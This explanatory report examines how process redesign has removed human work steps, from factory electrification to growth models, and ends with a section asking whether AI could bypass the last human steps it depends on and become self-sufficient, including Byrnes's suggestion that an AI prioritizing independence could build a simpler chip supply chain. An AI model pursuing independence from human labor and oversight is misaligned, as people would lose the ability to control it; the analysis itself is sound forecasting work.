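The 1950 US census is the closest thing to such a list, although it lists occupations rather than steps. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, followed the census's 271 detailed occupations to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation. Others disappeared because people no longer wanted the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because newer technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators.

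According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, which draws on a report in Quartz, 32 of 270 occupations were lost to falling demand, five to obsolescence and one to automation. The total is 38, or about one in seven, over sixty years.

Obsolescence is close to bypassing. For example, a telephone call carried a message without anyone having to turn it into Morse code and back. If obsolescence counts as bypassing, then bypassing ended five occupations and automation ended one, but six occupations are too few to support a ratio, and the labels involve a lot of judgment. Some of the 32 may belong with the five, because easier housekeeping may be one reason fewer people wanted to live in boardinghouses. Even the elevator operator is a mixed case, because machinery took over stopping the car level with the floor, but passengers now press the button themselves.

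Frey and Osborne labeled 70 occupations by hand and judged 37 of them fully automatable with the technology of 2013, including accountants, loan officers and couriers. Bessen also found that three years later, companies had not fully automated any of the 37. That counts against the labels, but three years is a short test, since the changes in the table took much longer. The census comparison has a similar limit because it ends in 2010, before AI could do much office work.

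### What an occupation count misses

An occupation consists of several steps, and it can stay in the census as long as enough people still do some of them. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) give the automatic telephone exchange as an example of technology that sharply reduced demand for an occupation. Yet the United States still had some telephone operators in 2010, so Bessen does not count the occupation as lost to automation, even though hardly anyone still connected ordinary calls by hand. When a technology covers only a narrow set of tasks, Liu and colleagues expect workers to spend the time they save on their other tasks. The occupation may then hardly shrink, or may even grow, even though people no longer do one of its steps.

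Weaving lost its steps in this gradual way. In an earlier version of his paper, Bessen (2015) describes nineteenth-century inventions that dealt with single tasks, such as replacing an empty bobbin or fixing a broken thread. Some made a task quicker, and others made it necessary less often. Weavers kept their job title while nearly all the labor needed to make a yard of cloth disappeared. In *Why automation doesn't mean a robot is going to take your job*, Bessen adds that demand for cloth eventually stopped growing fast enough to offset further improvements, which then reduced the number of jobs.

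Redesign can also remove exchanges between two occupations. Before desktop publishing, a designer drew a page and sent it to typesetters, who pasted up a version for the designer to correct and return. Once designers could lay out the finished page on a computer, they no longer needed this exchange. In employment figures, this change appears only as fewer typesetters and more graphic designers.

Job losses can also exaggerate how much work has been eliminated. Airline kiosks moved work from ticket agents to travelers, and Bessen points out that self-service may even increase the total labor. He does not call this automation, and this report calls it relocation.

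Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon (2026), in *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth*, tried to trace individual tasks by comparing 114,873 task descriptions from a 1977 government dictionary of occupations with 20,024 from the 2018 edition of O\*NET, the database that Frey and Osborne used. Where the wording did not match, they used a language model to classify the old task as surviving under another description, absorbed into a broader task, split into several, or having no counterpart. This lets them distinguish a task that one occupation lost from a task that nobody seems to do anymore. For example, counting bananas survived as part of counting, weighing and bundling items, but they found no successor to taking a test skein off a tube and hanging it on a board.

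Manual and technical work made up 49 of the 100 most widely shared tasks in 1977 and 22 in 2018. Among 100 tasks that belonged to only one occupation, the number fell from 58 to 33. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon suggest that automation explains much of this decline, but their data cannot establish that, because tasks would also disappear from the lists if companies redesigned the process or moved the work abroad. Some tasks may also be missing because the 2018 database has only about a sixth as many descriptions as the 1977 one.

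Neither Bessen's study nor this one estimates what share of the steps that disappeared were removed by redesigning the process, so the frequency of bypassing is unknown. The occupation count shows that automation seldom eliminates whole occupations, but bypassing could still be either common or rare among the steps within them.

### How electricity spread through factories

The evidence on how long a redesign can take is much better, and the fullest record is of the electrification of American factories. Devine (1983) reconstructed that history in *From Shafts to Wires*, largely from what engineers wrote at the time.

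In a typical nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if this meant carrying parts back and forth between operations. A large plant could have thousands of feet of shafts and belts, and workers had to oil the shafts, align the belts and shorten them when they stretched.

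Manufacturers probably began using electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor that turned the same shafts. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way, which let the mill use power from a dam upriver.

In the 1890s some companies began dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. The company could stop one group without stopping the others, and architects could put workshops in separate wings, which would have been awkward to reach with belts from a central shaft.

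The final stage was a motor on each machine and no shafts. A few manufacturers tried this before 1900, but most engineers advised against it except for the largest machines. Machines in a group seldom all work at full power together, so a motor that drives the group only has to meet their average demand, with some margin. Separate motors must each meet their own machine's peak demand, so their total capacity was often five to seven times as large. By 1904 most observers expected individual motors to become standard for nearly all large tools, but Devine concludes that they became the usual method only after the First World War.

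An earlier report by Devine, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, contains the figures behind the electric share of all the power capacity that drove factory machines:

| Year | Electric share |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% |
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |
| 1939 | 86% |

Electricity therefore took about 36 years to reach half of the total. These figures include motors that turned the old shafts, so the redesign of the factory floor came later than they suggest. They also measure horsepower rather than the number of machines. Individual motors need much more capacity, so part of the rise in the 1920s came from added horsepower for the same machines.

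Salesmen first promoted motors as a way to save coal. Using motors to drive machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost, so the saving was less than 1 percent of that cost. Owners gained much more once the shafts were gone, because they could arrange machines in the order of the work and install overhead cranes anywhere in the plant. Roofs could also be lighter because they no longer had to hold up the shafts. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that the new factories could be on a single floor, with materials moving through in a line.

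In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia, summarized reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same machinery, floor space and number of workers. These reports came from manufacturers who were pleased with the change, so they probably overstate the typical gain. But output per hour across American manufacturing did rise later, by 12 percent between 1909 and 1919 and by 72 percent in the next ten years.

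David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electricity and a change in the labor market. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Ford's assembly-line methods were also spreading at the time.

### Why sound old factories slowed the change

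Paul David made electrification a famous example among economists with a 1990 essay that used it to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. In later work, he and Wright attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to old factories that still worked well enough to be worth keeping.

An invented example shows why. Suppose an old mill costs 80 cents per yard of cloth to run, including wages, coal and materials. A new electric mill would cost 60 cents a yard to run, plus 30 cents to recover the cost of the building and machines, for a total of 90 cents. If an old-style mill costs as much to build, a company starting from nothing would pay $1.10 a yard with the old design, so it chooses electricity. The owner of the existing mill has already paid for it and compares 90 cents with 80, so he is right to keep it even though the electric mill is the better design. He will switch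 when the old mill wears out, or when higher wages push its running costs above the full cost of a new one.

Devine's evidence fits this reasoning. Few manufacturers would write off working equipment early, and electric utilities had more success with companies putting up new buildings. A shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to turn its old shafts in 1962. But favorable investment conditions in the 1920s led companies to build many new plants, which they could design around individual motors.

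The change was also slow because toolmakers in 1901 generally did not build machines that could connect directly to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their products. Electricity was not yet widely available either. In 1909 factories generated their own power for 64 percent of their motor capacity, but ten years later they bought the power for 57 percent of it. In 1905 Detroit Edison, an electric utility, offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering for free. Companies needed that help because installing motors did not automatically raise productivity.

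Old facilities and equipment matter less in a fast-growing industry. If capacity doubles every three years, at least three-quarters of it is less than six years old at any time. AI data centers are closer to this situation than the power grids, mines and chemical plants that supply them.

For a factory with a motor on each machine, compared with one that ran on shafts and belts, the tally is:

| Outcome | Steps |
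|---|---|
| Automated | None of the steps described here |
| Simplified | Lifting heavy pieces into machines, which gave way to operating a crane; changing a machine's speed, which gave way to adjusting a control |
| Eliminated | Oiling shafts; aligning and shortening belts; much of the carrying between distant machines |
| Relocated | Generating power, from the factory to the utility |
| New human steps | Installing and maintaining motors and wiring |

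### Coal and the limit of land

A much larger substitution may have taken place during the Industrial Revolution, when coal helped free Britain from the limits of its land. An economy without coal gets most of its heat from wood and much of its motion from animals that eat hay and oats. Growing more wood or feed takes more land. A coal mine takes up very little land, and its coal provides heat and, with a steam engine, motion.

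*Explosive growth from substitution*, a forum essay, applies this history to AI. Its historical evidence comes from a growth model that Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025. From about 1750, Britain's population, wages and capital stock all grew quickly. If production had still needed land as much as before, land would have become much scarcer relative to everything else, and rents would have soared. But rents stayed close to flat, which implies that land had become less critical. The essay attributes this change to steam power and coal because they spread at about the same time.

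The rents are good evidence that land stopped holding the economy back, but weaker evidence that coal was the reason. Britain also imported cotton, sugar, timber and later a lot of grain, so part of its need for land moved abroad. The three economists were mainly trying to establish when English productivity began to grow, so the emphasis on escaping from land comes partly from the essay.

The essay's author asks whether AI could do for labor what coal did for land, but cautions that labor's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s and that labor has far more kinds of use than farmland had. The author suggests measuring how much labor goes into AI's entire supply chain, from chip design to electricity, and knew of no serious attempt to do so. This measurement would not require guessing what future AI will be able to do, but it could be misleading if a few indispensable workers earned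 only a tiny share of the income.

Land is an input, whereas most of the cases above concern human tasks. An ironmaster who replaced half of his charcoal with coal needed about half as much woodland for fuel, so he benefited even though he still needed the rest, whereas a half-finished repair is usually worth nothing. Coal also created a lot of human work, because people had to mine and transport it.

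Britain still needed land to feed its people even after land stopped limiting its growth. Labor could likewise stop limiting how fast the AI industry grows long before AI could run without people. The history of coal therefore supports a forecast of rapid growth better than it supports a forecast of self-sufficient AI.

### Conditions that favored bypassing

Redesign was easiest where one organization controlled every stage that had to change. Ford could abolish invoices because it ran its own purchasing, receiving and payments, and because its suppliers could hardly refuse. Henry Ford had gone much further in the early 1920s by bringing mining, lumber, glass, shipping and rail freight into the company. According to Devine, within five years Ford eliminated more than $200 million of inventories and cut the time from ore in the mine to finished car from 14 days to 3.4. Cutting the stockpiles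 presumably also removed much of the work of storing and rehandling materials.

Where nobody has that much control, shared standards can replace it, as they did for containers and wafer pods. But standards take time to settle, and containers didn't have a full set until 14 years after their first voyage.

Whether volume can pay for a redesign depends on how much of the same product the process will handle before the product changes. High volume helped pay for the redesign with California's tomatoes. Clothing companies also sell in enormous volume, but their styles change too often.

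Buyers also have to accept the result, as the canneries did with firmer tomatoes. Acceptance can take longer than the engineering. According to Fox News, automatic elevators existed by 1900, but Americans took about fifty years to become comfortable riding in them.

Electrification and the adoption of the tomato harvester both sped up when labor became more expensive, and electrification also depended on companies building new plants. More expensive labor or a new plant can make a design worth adopting years after engineers have shown that it works.

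These conditions all come from cases whose outcomes are already known, so they are less reliable as predictions than they may look. Project Natick met several of them. Microsoft controlled the servers and the software, bought equipment in very large numbers, and had customers who mostly did not need to know where their data was. The servers in the vessel also failed less often than those on land, but Microsoft still did not adopt the design.

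## What removing a task does to a weak link

Economists who study growth have a formula for how much weak links hold back an economy. They mostly use it to study automation, but it also shows what happens when a redesign removes a task that only people could do.

### The ceiling that human tasks set

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts many models of AI and growth into a common notation. In one of them, the economy has a range of tasks of total size N. Machines can do a part of size β (beta), and only people can do the rest, N − β. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how well tasks substitute for one another. If ρ is 1, more of one task fully makes up for less of another. If ρ is below zero, tasks substitute poorly and every task is a weak link.

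Suppose the economy has K units of machinery and L units of labor, and spreads each evenly over its tasks. Each machine task gets K/β and each human task gets L/(N − β). Total output, Y, is then:

Y = [β(K/β)^ρ + (N − β)(L/(N − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Now let the amount of machinery grow without limit. When ρ is negative, the first term shrinks to zero, because a huge number raised to a negative power is tiny. Output approaches a ceiling:

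L × (N − β)^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

The ceiling depends only on the amount of labor and on the gap between N and β. Automating a task closes the gap by raising β, and eliminating a human task closes it by lowering N. If ρ is −1, the ceiling is simply L divided by the square of the gap:

| Change | N | β | Gap | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 100L |
| Automate 0.05 more | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 400L |
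| Eliminate 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 400L |
| Eliminate 0.05, but add 0.02 of new human work | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 204L |

Halving the gap quadruples the ceiling because the same workers can put twice as much labor into each remaining task, and half as many scarce tasks limit output. New human work lowers the ceiling sharply for the same reason. The redesign in the last row adds less than half as much human work as it removes, but that addition eliminates about two-thirds of the gain. A redesign that added as much as it removed would gain nothing.

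Simplifying a task so that a machine can do it has the same effect on the gap as automating it, but relocating the task leaves the gap unchanged.

Automating a task and eliminating it have the same effect only when machinery is unlimited. Trammell and Korinek point out that automation makes labor go further but spreads machinery over more tasks. An eliminated task needs no machines. If there are 100 units of machinery for each unit of labor and ρ is −1, output at the starting point is about 55L. Automating another 0.05 of the tasks raises it to 87L, while eliminating 0.05 raises it to 94L.

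As long as β is below N, output is zero when L is zero, so AI can't be self-sufficient until β reaches N. At that point, people have no essential tasks left and labor no longer limits output. But Trammell and Korinek show that output again approaches a ceiling if production also needs a fixed resource, such as land, that has no good substitute.

Lowering N in the formula makes sense only when buyers will accept what the new process produces. Tesla could drop the fiberglass mats because the cars were just as quiet without them. The formula doesn't include this condition because it leaves out what each task is for. Trammell and Korinek let N vary to study the creation of new tasks, and they find that when tasks substitute poorly, creating one is never worthwhile. By the same logic, removing a task would always be worthwhile, even if the task were fitting the brakes to a car.

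Workers in the formula can also move freely between tasks. In practice, a longshoreman who no longer has to sort cargo can't start diagnosing faults in a chip factory. If the remaining steps need scarce specialists, removing easy steps would therefore raise output by less than the formula implies.

### Jones and Tonetti's forecasts

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti used a related model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) to estimate how AI might affect American growth. They measure how easily tasks substitute for one another by the *elasticity* of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ), and set it at 0.3. The example above, with ρ at −1, has an elasticity of 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.3, halving the gap multiplies the ceiling by about 2.7 instead of four.

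They estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In their model, automation raises output, and some of that output pays for research, which leads to more automation. Growth therefore speeds up, but slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are then 13 percent higher than they would be at a constant growth rate.

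In a faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

These figures come from the draft of March 2026 and are still changing. In Jones and Tonetti's January draft, incomes in 2060 were 19 percent above the trend. Jones's slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), put them about 15 percent above it and raise growth in 2040 to 13 percent in the faster scenario. In the historical scenario, the acceleration is slow in all three versions.

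Jones and Tonetti also estimate that GDP would rise by only about 18 percent if machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. The other two-thirds would limit output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar result from a newer essay by Jones, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent. The gain is only slightly larger despite the larger share, probably because Jones now assumes that tasks substitute even less well. An elasticity of 0.2 would give the 19 percent figure.

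The 18 percent gain excludes anything the replaced workers might do next. If they could do the remaining work as productively as the people and machines already doing it, the same formula would give a gain of almost 80 percent. Not all accountants and programmers would make good electricians, so the true figure would lie between the two. The long-run simulations allow labor to move between tasks.

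### What a fixed list of tasks leaves out

The model's list of tasks never changes. Jones and Tonetti explain that each task has to be something people have always done, such as tilling the soil. New technology provides new *procedures* for the same task. For example, farmers first tilled by hand, later used an ox and plow, and now use a satellite-guided tractor.

They used ChatGPT to estimate how much of the work machines had taken over. For the car industry, their instructions asked for 100 tasks that people or machines did in 1950 and still do today, so the list can't include a task that disappeared in between or one that a redesign created. The instructions mention exterior painting as a task that is now fully automated, but Tesla's Cybercab needs no paint shop. Many grain farmers have even stopped tilling. They plant directly into the stubble of the last crop and kill weeds with herbicide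 instead of a plow.

How much this matters depends partly on how broadly one defines a task. If the task is "prepare the field for planting", then planting without tilling is another procedure for it, and the model can represent the change as higher productivity. Past redesigns show up in the historical data that Jones and Tonetti use. For example, containers raised output per hour on the docks, and the data include that gain even if no one recorded that sorting cargo on the pier had disappeared. A forecast based on those data therefore includes some redesign, at roughly its past pace.

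The forecast would be too low if AI made redesign faster, or if designers could remove the tasks that machines would otherwise take longest to learn. Jones and Tonetti include a case in which machines never learn 3 percent of tasks. Growth in that case is almost the same as in the others for about 75 years, but eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. Removing those tasks would matter far more in the long run than removing the same amount of work that machines were about to take over.

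A fixed list of tasks could also make the forecast too high, because it leaves out the new human steps that redesign creates. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that when tasks substitute poorly, adding new ones could easily reduce output. They tried a version of the model in which new kinds of goods could bring new tasks. It was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions, so they kept the simpler one.

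### McCluskey's and Coey's replies

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, more than twice Jones's fastest figure. He notes that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks, but he mainly objects that automation will be much faster than the model allows. He expects that around the end of this decade, robots will be able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person. It would then hardly matter how poorly tasks substitute for human labor, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy.

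Laundry-folding robots have improved fast enough to make this plausible, but sewing a sleeve or installing a wiring harness would be a better test. McCluskey thinks Jones's model would produce McCluskey's own growth forecast with his assumptions, but he doesn't report running it.

One of McCluskey's points does concern the length of the list, N. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for decades include running a kindergarten, caring for a patient with dementia and playing professional sports. McCluskey replies that some of these tasks may not be necessary for economic growth. For example, a company can build more robots and power stations without professional sports. This reduces N without redesigning anything, because it changes which output one is trying to expand. The reply applies less to another of Jones and Tonetti's examples, rewiring a renovated building, because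 factories need electricians too.

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) responds to the January draft and suggests several ways to extend its model. The one closest to redesign lets researchers concentrate on bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, but Coey expects companies to have strong incentives to work on whichever tasks are holding them back.

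The tomato harvest supports Coey's argument, since manufacturers automated sorting once it had become most of the labor left on the harvester. Research aimed at a bottleneck could also find a way to remove the task, but Coey discusses only making it more productive, and his equations keep the list of tasks fixed.

His other suggestions have little to do with redesign. He proposes modeling AI's improvement of itself separately from other research, and allowing that AI may make research more productive. He would also count AI systems as digital workers, whose numbers can grow much faster than the human workforce, and let people and machines do a bottleneck task together. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. Since neither he nor McCluskey relies on eliminating tasks, faster redesign would be another reason to expect more growth than Jones and Tonetti do.

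### Why steps depend on their neighbors

All these models treat tasks as separate, so a machine can take over one without affecting how the others are done. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) instead models a company's work as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand or have AI do it and then check the result. AI can also do several consecutive steps, called a *chain*, and the person then checks only the final output.

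A single check covers a chain of any length. But the chain succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, and the person has to restart it after each failure.

In an invented example, a job has ten steps that each take six minutes by hand, and checking an AI's output takes ten minutes. If AI succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time, no chain saves time, so a person does everything in an hour. If it succeeds 90 percent of the time, the best plan is a single chain of all ten steps, which takes the person about 29 minutes on average, including repeated attempts. Improving AI's success rate from 50 to 80 percent would therefore save no time, while improving it from 80 to 90 percent would cut the person's time by about half. For this reason, Demirer and colleagues expect companies to reorganize suddenly once AI passes a threshold.

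Demirer and colleagues assume a fixed set of steps, but the same arithmetic shows why removing a step can save more time than the step takes. Suppose AI succeeds 90 percent of the time at each of nine steps in a ten-step job, but only a person can do the fifth. The person has to check one chain of AI steps before the fifth step and another after it, and the job takes about 38 minutes. If a redesign eliminates the fifth step, the two chains can join, and the job takes about 26 minutes. Removing the six-minute step saves about twelve minutes because it also removes a check.

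Demirer and colleagues tested their theory with tasks from O\*NET and data on how people use Anthropic's AI models. AI tended to do steps that were next to each other. When the steps suited to AI were scattered through an occupation's work, AI did fewer of them. Among similar steps in different occupations, AI was more likely to do those whose neighboring steps it also did. This last finding is the most persuasive of the three, since it makes it less likely that the pattern arises only because AI happens to be good at neighboring kinds of work. A language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, which weakens the evidence.

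Steps can also depend on each other because one decision has to match another. *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) gives the example of a retailer that chooses what to recommend and what to stock. Suppose customers buy only their ideal product, and the best seller is ideal for 40 percent of them. A shop that recommends and stocks only the best seller then sells to 40 percent of customers. If AI learns to predict every customer's ideal product but the stock stays the same, the shop still sells to only 40 percent. If the stock changes to match the recommendations, it can sell to everyone.

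Agrawal and colleagues contrast this with a *modular* business, in which each decision has some value on its own. Their example is Amazon, whose customers may buy a product because it is in stock and convenient, even if it isn't their best match. A modular business can adopt AI for a single decision without changing much else. A business whose decisions are closely linked may gain nothing from AI at first, but can gain more than the modular one once its departments coordinate.

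Such links can delay automation. Feigenbaum and Gross, cited in AEI's *To understand AI adoption focus on the interdependencies*, found that AT&T was slow to automate its switchboards because connecting calls was tied to nearly every other part of its business. Ford likewise had to change purchasing, receiving and payment together.

### An illustration with twenty steps

A simple calculation shows how much bypassing could change the chance that a process runs without human steps. The numbers are invented because nobody has measured how often designers can bypass a step that machines fail to learn.

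Suppose people now do 20 essential steps, and there is a 90 percent chance that machines can do each one by some future date. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that machines can do all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. On average, two steps would still need people.

If designers can bypass half of the steps that machines can't do, each step has a 95 percent chance of no longer needing a person, and the chance that none of the 20 steps needs one rises to about 0.36. If every bypass also creates one new step with the same 95 percent chance, the overall chance is about 0.34.

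The new steps lower the ceiling much less here than in the formula at the start, where they cut it from 400L to 204L, because that formula assumed people would have to do the new work. Here, the work will probably be done by machines or removed by a further redesign. So the number of steps a redesign adds matters less than whether they are easy to automate, as sorting tomatoes on a belt turned out to be.

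Independence is a strong assumption. A robot hand that can handle loose cables would help with many different repairs, so if machines learn one difficult step, they are more likely to learn others. To allow for this, suppose robotics has an even chance of going well or badly. If it goes well, machines can do each step with a probability of 98 percent, and if it goes badly, 82 percent. The average is still 90 percent, but the chance of complete success is much higher:

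| How the steps are related | No bypassing | Half of the failures bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Robotics goes well or badly for all of them | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| All succeed or fail together | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Correlation raises the chance of complete success because failures cluster in the same cases, leaving more cases with none. It also makes bypassing less important. Bypassing triples the chance of complete success when the steps are independent, but adds only five percentage points when they all succeed or fail together.

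Redesigning one step can also make another worse, as when Tesla's castings made some crash repairs harder. If this happens often, the chance of removing all 20 steps could be lower than the figure that assumes independence, even if designers could bypass each step separately.

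## Could AI bypass the last human steps it depends on?

The argument that AI could escape its dependence on people by redesigning its own supply chain rests on four premises:

1. A task list describes the steps that a process needs in its present design.
2. That design is a choice, and another design could produce the same result through different steps.
3. Designers have often removed hard steps that no machine could do.
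4. Capable AI will make design work much cheaper and faster.

If all four are true, AI could become self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain and copy itself with no humans left, before machines can do every step on today's list. The argument doesn't establish whether the gap would be a few months or decades.

### What the lists measure

The claim about task lists is close to true by definition, but it matters because many forecasts start from them. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum use task-based measures to describe which workers AI may affect. Some measures rate whether AI could in principle speed up a task, and others record which tasks people already use AI for. Both kinds take the tasks as given. That makes sense when the aim is to help people who hold today's jobs,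 but it provides little information about how long AI will depend on human labor.

Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research, grouped into six categories, each with a score from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Forecasters could plot the share of automated tasks over time and extrapolate, but the projection would be misleading if someone found a way to do the research without some of the tasks.

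Lists of tasks can also make AI look closer to independence from human labor than it is. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls predicting job automation from benchmarks a fundamentally flawed approach, and uses GDPval, OpenAI's expensive collection of realistic job tasks, as its example. A person in a job also has to work out what needs doing and notice when something has gone wrong, and a list of ready-made tasks leaves out much of this. So there is good reason to distrust the lists, but they may not always err in the same direction.

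### Other ways to make robots and chips

Timothy B. Lee doubts that self-sufficient AI is near, but he agrees that the present design is partly a choice. In Cotra and Lee's interview, he imagines cheap, reliable robots with poor hands and thinks they could still do most tasks, although the world's machines might need bigger knobs. The robot would still have to turn the knob, but the step would be simpler because it would no longer require fine control of the fingers.

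Simpler hands would also make robots easier to mass-produce. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) identifies the *reducer* as the part most likely to run short. A reducer is a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one, and a humanoid robot typically needs 20 to 40 of them. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand. If most companies built hands like that, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. Bigger knobs on factory machines would let robots use simpler hands, so the same supply of reducers could go into more robots.

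Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the chip supply chain is so complicated because companies have optimized it for cost, and that an AI that prioritized independence over cost could choose a simpler one. Only one company makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print patterns on the most advanced chips. An electron beam can draw equally fine patterns, and Byrnes considers the equipment far easier to build. But the beam is very slow, because it draws the pattern bit by bit instead of printing a whole section at once. Byrnes suggests that AI could fill enormous warehouses with electron-beam machines, which no human business would pay for.

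This would replace a difficult process with a slow one, much as Floridi recommends, but it could require many more machines. Suppose an ultraviolet machine prints 200 wafers an hour and an electron-beam machine takes ten hours per wafer. AI would then need 2,000 electron-beam machines to replace one ultraviolet machine, and would have to maintain all of them. It would still need to etch the wafers, add layers of material and make extremely pure chemicals.

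AI might be a less demanding customer than people, though, so some of the things that blocked past redesigns would not matter to it. People kept sewing shirts and picking salad tomatoes partly because buyers wanted soft cloth and unbruised fruit. An AI that made chips for its own use could accept large, slow ones as long as it had enough power to run them.

### What the past cases support

Designers have removed many hard steps, but none of the redesigned processes ran without people. People still secure containers on ships, sort tomatoes on harvesters and repair the machines in chip factories. The cases therefore support a forecast of less, and often easier, human work better than a forecast of no human work. Most of them are also famous successes, so they don't show how often such redesigns succeed.

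However, hardly any of these designers were trying to remove every worker. A grower with three sorters on a harvester had little to gain by replacing them. Project Natick came closest to trying, but people still supplied the power and raised the vessel at the end. Owners usually stopped once the remaining workers were cheap, so the record doesn't show that the last steps are impossible to remove.

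### How much cheap design work would help

AI could make new processes easier to design without making them much quicker to put into use. Davenport found that companies spent far more effort on implementing new processes than on designing them. Factories also took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), an essay by two of the three, counts electricity as a "normal" technology in this sense, even though it transformed industry.

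Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent. They complain that people often identify a bottleneck and end the discussion there, when they should next ask whether institutions could run trials faster or replace part of them with computer simulations. This is close to asking whether a step can be bypassed. They disagree with the redesign argument mainly about speed and who does the work.

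They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. Redesign involves both kinds of task. Deciding which part of a car factory to rethink is open-ended, but Tesla could check whether the fiberglass mats were useless by measuring the noise in a car without them. AI may therefore help most where somebody can easily test a proposed change.

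Ajeya Cotra expects organizations in the AI industry to adopt AI with much less delay. In a footnote to her Planned Obsolescence post, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption there by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. The industry is not a heavily regulated consumer business, and AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can. They could also take over the work of suppliers that moved too slowly. By then, she thinks, earlier AI systems would have automated much of the supply chain, so newer ones would fit into it quickly.

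Two years is short for any change that needs new buildings, even though AI companies have plenty of money and taking over suppliers helped Henry Ford. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. TSMC started building its first Arizona chip plant in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Cotra's estimate is more plausible for tasks that AI can take over by operating existing equipment.

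### The debate between Cotra and Lee

In Cotra and Lee's interview in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years above 50 percent. Cotra's post adds that it might happen within five years. In the interview, Lee puts the chance below 10 percent within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

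Much of the disagreement is about whether robots are limited more by their software or their hardware. Cotra thinks control software is the larger problem, as it was for self-driving cars. Lee thinks robots' hands and balance are also far behind ours, and he worries even more about battery life, wear and repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

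Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. He bases much of this forecast on Starship's sidewalk delivery robot. Six years before the interview, he wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though he doubts that they needed any major breakthrough.

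Denain and Rivière's figures suggest it could go faster. They estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand surged at the end of 2027 because robots had become able to do most manual work, they think companies could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. If that rate then doubled every year, total production would pass 100 million between late 2033 and late 2034, six or seven years after the surge. This calculation ignores robots that break, and nobody knows whether the doubling would continue. But Denain and Rivière also leave out robots that help build other robots, which could speed up production.

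The best recent evidence on reliability comes from a trial of Sunday's laundry robots in 20 homes. None had a hardware failure, but they averaged only about six sessions per home, so the trial can't show whether they would last for years.

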